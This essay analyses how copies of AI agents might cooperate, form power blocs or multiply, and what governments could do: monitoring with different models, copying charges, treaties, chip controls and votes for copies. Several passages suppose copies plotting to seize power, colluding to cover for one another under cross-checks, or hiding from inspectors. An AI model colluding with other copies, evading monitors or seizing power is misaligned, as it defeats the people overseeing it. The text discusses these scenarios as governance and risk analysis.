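Different instructions can turn copies against one another, and they make it harder for them to predict each other's choices. Kundu and colleagues note that two agents are exact copies only if they have the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. A copy that works for a bank and one that works for the bank's regulator may have only the model in common.

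Copies also diverge as they remember different things. Shulman proposed regularly replacing them with fresh ones, but each fresh copy needs time to read its files. If that takes 10 minutes, hourly resets use a sixth of the working time. Daily resets use only 0.7%, but leave a whole day for a copy's motives to change. Resetting to a copy saved after it has read the files avoids the delay, but preserves any change in motives that the reading caused.

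Retraining could end a bloc within months. Copies that wanted to seize power would have to act before their developer replaced their model, or make sure the next model shared their goals. The developer could also change every copy it hosts by altering one stored model, which is much easier than changing the minds of a million human conspirators.

Uniformity among copies can help a rebellion as well as its opponents. Anderson warns that a single feature of a shared working environment could cause many instances to misbehave at once, even without a secret plan. He recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another family, because a copy might fail in the same way as the agents it monitors.

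Impostors can also undermine cooperation among copies. In the computing-time example, suppose a fraction q of supposed copies are impostors who always inform, while genuine copies always choose alike. A genuine copy then gets 2(1 − q) hours on average by staying silent and 1 hour by informing. Genuine copies can therefore benefit from cooperating as long as fewer than half of the supposed copies are impostors. A plot to seize power is much more fragile, because one impostor could expose it.

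Current models are easy to fool about how similar they are to each other. In Kundu and colleagues' experiments, Gemini and Claude cooperated because of similarity scores even when told the scores came from dice rolls or coin tosses. Models also overestimated their similarity when they could read another model's answers and explanations. Their answers to a set of very hard exam questions differed so much that they almost always defected when the similarity score came from comparing those answers. They cooperated much more often when they judged the similarity themselves.

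More capable models might be better at checking whether another agent runs the same model, but even proof that it does would not show whose side it is on. The police, for example, could run a copy and instruct it to inform on the others.

### How many powers a few models would leave

Suppose 10,000 organisations run copies of three AI models, each from a different developer. The number of independent powers depends on what the copies do when their orders or goals conflict.

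| What the copies follow | Independent powers |
|---|---|
| Instructions from the organisation that runs them | Up to 10,000 |
| Instructions from their developer | 3 |
| Goals that all copies of a model share | 3 |
| A binding agreement among the three groups of copies | 1 |

*AGIs as collectives*, a forum post, suggests it might be useful to think of a group of cooperating agents as one artificial general intelligence. This makes sense if copies follow their developer or a shared goal, but not if they work for competing organisations and put those organisations first. Anthropic's programming experiment mostly fits the second case, because the agents fought for the tasks their users had given them.

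Even 10,000 separate organisations might not make decisions independently. If they all used one model to set prices, they might all charge the same high price, as Anthropic's sellers did. Customers would be little better off than under a monopoly, although the profits would go to 10,000 owners and nobody could order them all to act together in politics.

The second row depends on whether developers can still control copies after selling access to them. A developer that hosts its model can change every copy's instructions, but one that has published the model file can't recall it. Customers might not notice this difference until a crisis, when a developer that hosts its model could order the copies in rival companies and government offices to serve its own interests.

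Copies that followed a goal of their own would be the most dangerous to developers and customers, but current experiments offer little evidence that such blocs exist. A bloc's power would depend less on its size than on what it controlled, unless the law gave each copy a vote. A million copies in customer service could do less to overthrow a government than a thousand that ran its weapons and communications.

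A government could reduce this danger by dividing sensitive work among models from different developers and having them check one another. This would help most against failures that affect only one model. It would help less if the models could bargain, because they might agree to cover for one another, just as Shulman's superorganisms could agree to inspect one another.

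## Limits on copying and who could enforce them

If a rule stops copying early, the last copy adds more than it costs to run. In the earlier example, a limit of 156 copies instead of 625 means the last copy adds $4 an hour but costs $2. Whoever enforces the limit can largely decide who gets the $2 difference, so a rule that prevents a Malthusian economy can also concentrate power.

### Bostrom's case for a single authority

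In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom asked what selection among future minds would produce if nobody controlled it. He feared it would eliminate leisure and play first, and perhaps eventually consciousness, the same losses that Alexander later described.

Bostrom considered two remedies. An authority could screen every new agent and prevent unwanted kinds from arising, or it could tax agents that only multiply and subsidise those that also live in ways people value. Suppose that, without intervention, the agents that only multiply grow at 3% a day and make up 90% of all copies, while the others grow at 2%. A tax that slows the larger group by 0.1 percentage points can fund a subsidy that speeds up the smaller group by 0.9 points. Both then grow at 2.9%, so neither displaces the other.

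The levy is cheap, but a country with only the first kind of agent and no levy would grow at 3%. If the two countries started with the same number of copies, the one without the levy would have 99 times as many after about 12.6 years. Bostrom therefore argued that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could work, and that this would require a singleton.

Bostrom uses "singleton" so broadly that this conclusion is almost true by definition. He would count a world in which all advanced cultures shared the same basic values, or one in which everyone followed a moral code that enforced itself, for example by telling people to favour others who follow it. Such a code could restrain competition with nobody in charge. The conclusion is much more doubtful if a singleton has to be a government or ruler that nobody can overrule.

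### Three ways to avoid an unchosen future

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Farmland supported more people than hunting grounds of the same size, so farmers gradually displaced hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased.

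He lists three conditions that could prevent such a future:

- A world government bans practices that are profitable but unwanted.
- Several powers coordinate closely enough to restrain themselves.
- Defence is so much easier than attack that each community can ignore its competitors.

Only the first requires a single authority. As an example of the second, Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered places. They drew lots for the places, and each boat moved along by one every day. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. But a fisher can easily see another boat at his assigned place, whereas copies running in a foreign data centre are much harder to detect.

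If competition is certain to decide the future when all three conditions fail, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

With probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50%, the result is 21%. A result below 1% would require about 80% confidence in each safeguard, even assuming that the earlier ones had failed. The calculation gives only a minimum, because a world government might not restrain competition or might not last. Its weakest part is the assumption that competition always wins without these safeguards. Assadi himself notes that rapid technological change leaves selection little time to spread whatever works best at any one stage, though he expects that protection to weaken if progress slows.

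### When every copy has a vote

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider what would happen if digital minds mattered morally and had the same political rights as people. Suppose a country of ten million people spends $300 billion a year on an equal basic income. A person needs $12,000 a year to live, while a copy costs $1,000 a year to run. For simplicity, every person and every copy has a vote.

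| Copies | Copies' share of the vote | Basic income per person or copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $30,000 |
| 10 million | 50% | $15,000 |
| 15 million | 60% | $12,000 |
| 90 million | 90% | $3,000 |
| 290 million | 97% | $1,000 |

If 1,000 copies double in number every month, they outnumber people after just over 13 months. About 18 days later, the basic income falls below what a person needs. After 18 months it only just covers the cost of running a copy. Taxing copies could not make up the shortfall if the copies earned only their running costs, so the money would have to come from the owners of land, hardware and other scarce inputs.

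If copies could vote and all voted alike, whoever had copied fastest would win elections. The new majority could also change the property laws that human owners relied on. Dividing the budget by need would not protect people either, because $1,000 supports a copy for a year but a person for only a month.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that limits on copying digital minds might be fair if people would accept limits on their own reproduction in similar circumstances. If anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably restrict its use. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a parent could post a bond large enough to meet its offspring's needs, that a government could issue a fixed number of reproduction permits, or that a mind could share its vote with its copies.

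Under the last rule, a mind that made 999 copies would leave each of the 1,000 with a thousandth of a vote, so copying would bring no electoral advantage. A cheat could retrain each copy slightly and register it as a new mind. The office that decided which minds were really new would therefore have great influence over elections.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) add that a government might give illegally mass-produced copies less political power than similar minds created lawfully. This would remove a motive for making the copies, but it would penalise them for something their creators did.

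Another possibility is to create digital minds that want to protect people's share of resources. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise in which people receive 0.01% of all resources and digital minds receive the rest. If the economy became a million times as large, that 0.01% would be 100 times the size of today's economy. Digital voters who supported the compromise could maintain it without an outside enforcer, but whoever designed their preferences would have decided many future elections in advance.

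### Charging for copies or endowing them

A government could also make copying more expensive. In the 625-copy economy, a charge of $2 an hour on each copy raises the cost of a copy to $4 an hour, so copying stops at 156 copies. The government collects about $312 an hour, the same as the profit of a company that controlled all copying. A government trying to maximize revenue would choose this charge. The copies would still live on $2 an hour, because the state would take the other $2.

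An owner who hid one extra copy would avoid the charge and make almost $2 an hour, or about $17,000 a year. If the limit were 25 copies, a hidden copy would make nearly $8 an hour. A stricter limit makes cheating more profitable, so the government has to watch owners more closely.

Requiring owners to endow each copy with capital, a permanent version of Shulman and Bostrom's bond, would protect copies from being switched off for lack of money, as long as the owner can't take the capital back. It wouldn't reduce copying if the owner keeps what the copy earns. At 5% interest, a copy needs about $350,000 to cover running costs of $2 an hour forever. The owner loses $2 an hour in interest instead of paying $2 an hour in running costs, and so still stops copying at 625.

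If each copy has to receive enough capital to yield $4 an hour, or about $700,000, copying stops at 156 copies and each lives at twice subsistence. An owner who evaded the rule would save $2 an hour per copy. Courts would have to recognise copies as owners and protect them from the people who made them. The rule would spread wealth if copies made their own decisions, but if the 156 copies acted as a bloc, they would have a common fund of about $109 million.

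### Treaties between a few powers

If only one country charged for copying, the copying would move abroad, much as Hanson expected a local minimum wage to put the place that adopted it at a disadvantage. If a few countries controlled most of the world's hardware, they could agree on a common limit without forming a world government.

Assadi describes a proposal for environmental treaties in which each country deposits money and loses it if it cheats. A treaty limiting the copying of AI agents could do the same. Suppose secret copying earns a country $10 billion a year for two years, after which inspectors have an 80% chance of catching it. The deposit has to exceed $25 billion for cheating to lose money on average. But no deposit will deter a country that expects cheating to make it powerful enough to ignore the treaty.

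Rival powers might also build "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement automatically. Each side would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the software. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less technically skilled side could design the system and the more skilled side could inspect it. This works only if the less skilled side can build a system that can enforce the agreement.

A 2015 programming contest described by Assadi suggests how hard inspection would be. Contestants had to hide a trick in software for verifying nuclear disarmament while making the code look legitimate to expert judges. The winning program changed how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead.

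Inspectors would also need to know what was happening inside privately owned computers. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that would report only whether it had found a crime. It would then lose its memories of the search, like the treaty inspectors Shulman imagined. Everyone could examine the inspector's source code. But cryptography might make some activities easier to hide, and inspectors would have to check that each computer was running the approved version of the code.

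A treaty would leave several powers dominant, but each would gain far more control over its own citizens. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want several parts of society to share control of autonomous AI police and armies, to prevent a coup. Punishment would also be difficult. The threat of deletion wouldn't deter a copy that would sacrifice itself for a group, so the authorities might have to punish its creator or the whole group. A group with copies in many countries could survive action by any one country.

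### Controlling the supply of chips

Governments could limit access to chips instead of counting copies. The most advanced chips are made with lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, has sold commercially. A few governments could therefore enforce a limit by controlling exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, without searching every computer.

A limit on the number of machines would let hardware owners collect rent on them, unless governments taxed that rent or auctioned the right to buy machines. The limit would also give chipmaking countries power over everyone else. A country that built its own chip industry could escape the limit and sell machines at the high price the limit had created.

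Better software would also weaken the limit. If the number of equally capable copies each machine could run doubled every year, governments would have to halve the number of machines every year to keep the total number of copies the same. They could do this only by taking machines people already owned, which would require much more power than restricting new sales.

### Defence strong enough to ignore competitors

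If local defence were strong enough, groups would not need a global enforcer. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life partly because farming societies could not reach them until navigation improved. Assadi also gives the example of North Korea, which has about a twentieth of South Korea's economic output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul.

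A community with a strong defence could limit copying and accept slower growth, and a rival that copied without limit could not take anything from the community by force. How long this would last depends on how much faster the rival grows. Suppose the two start at the same size and the community can hold off an attacker up to 1,000 times its own size. If the community grows at 4% a year and the rival at 8%, the community is safe for about 183 years. If the community doesn't grow and the rival doubles every month, as in Hanson's economy of emulations, it is safe for about ten months.

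Defence would do more than the other proposals to keep power divided between communities, but each community's ruler could still hold all the power within it. Defence also wouldn't protect resources that nobody had claimed. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to resources in space could grow until societies without that access were powerless. A community that planned to limit copying might therefore have to compete for those resources before doing so.

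### Hanson's case against global control

Hanson accepts that unrestrained competition could change what future minds value, but he is wary of any government strong enough to stop it. In his Overcoming Bias post *Will World Government Rot?*, he argues that some kinds of systems decay with time and that global governance might make the whole world system decay faster. Assadi's examples are ageing organisms, software, legal systems and firms. A badly run company loses customers to its rivals, and a badly run country may lose people or territory, but a world government would have no rival to replace it.

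The comparison with firms and organisms makes decay plausible, but nobody has observed a world government, so we can't estimate how fast one would decay. One might also last a long time despite governing badly. In a passage that Assadi quotes, Bryan Caplan argues that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might make it more stable.

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson says he had overlooked the most worrying case, a world government that is competent but has bad values. Such a government might use futarchy, his proposal for choosing policies with betting markets, to pursue a goal that most people held sacred. If the goal were wrong, better methods would only help the government achieve it. One of his earlier fears was a government that forbade space colonisation. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he imagines a long struggle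 between such a government and rebels looking for a way to expand.

The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people who suffered under a world government could not escape by moving to another country. A global limit on copying would create the same problem for a company or AI agent that the authorities refused to license.

A world authority could in principle limit copying and leave everything else to national governments. That would preserve competition in most areas and reduce the risk of decay. But the authority would have to inspect any computer that could run a copy. If most work and political activity took place on those computers, even an authority with only this task could observe nearly everything, and its officials could use what they learned to stay in office.

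### What current laws cover

The main AI laws in force do not limit how many copies of a model a company may run. The European Union's AI Act, whose duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, mentions models that copy themselves among the risks from the most capable models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes their control. Both laws identify the models they cover mainly by the computing power used to train them, so running more copies does not by itself create new duties.

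Ohio House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and deny them legal personhood, including the right to own property. Copies then could not vote or own an endowment. Ohio could still charge for copies or limit hardware, because those rules would apply to the people and companies that run the copies.
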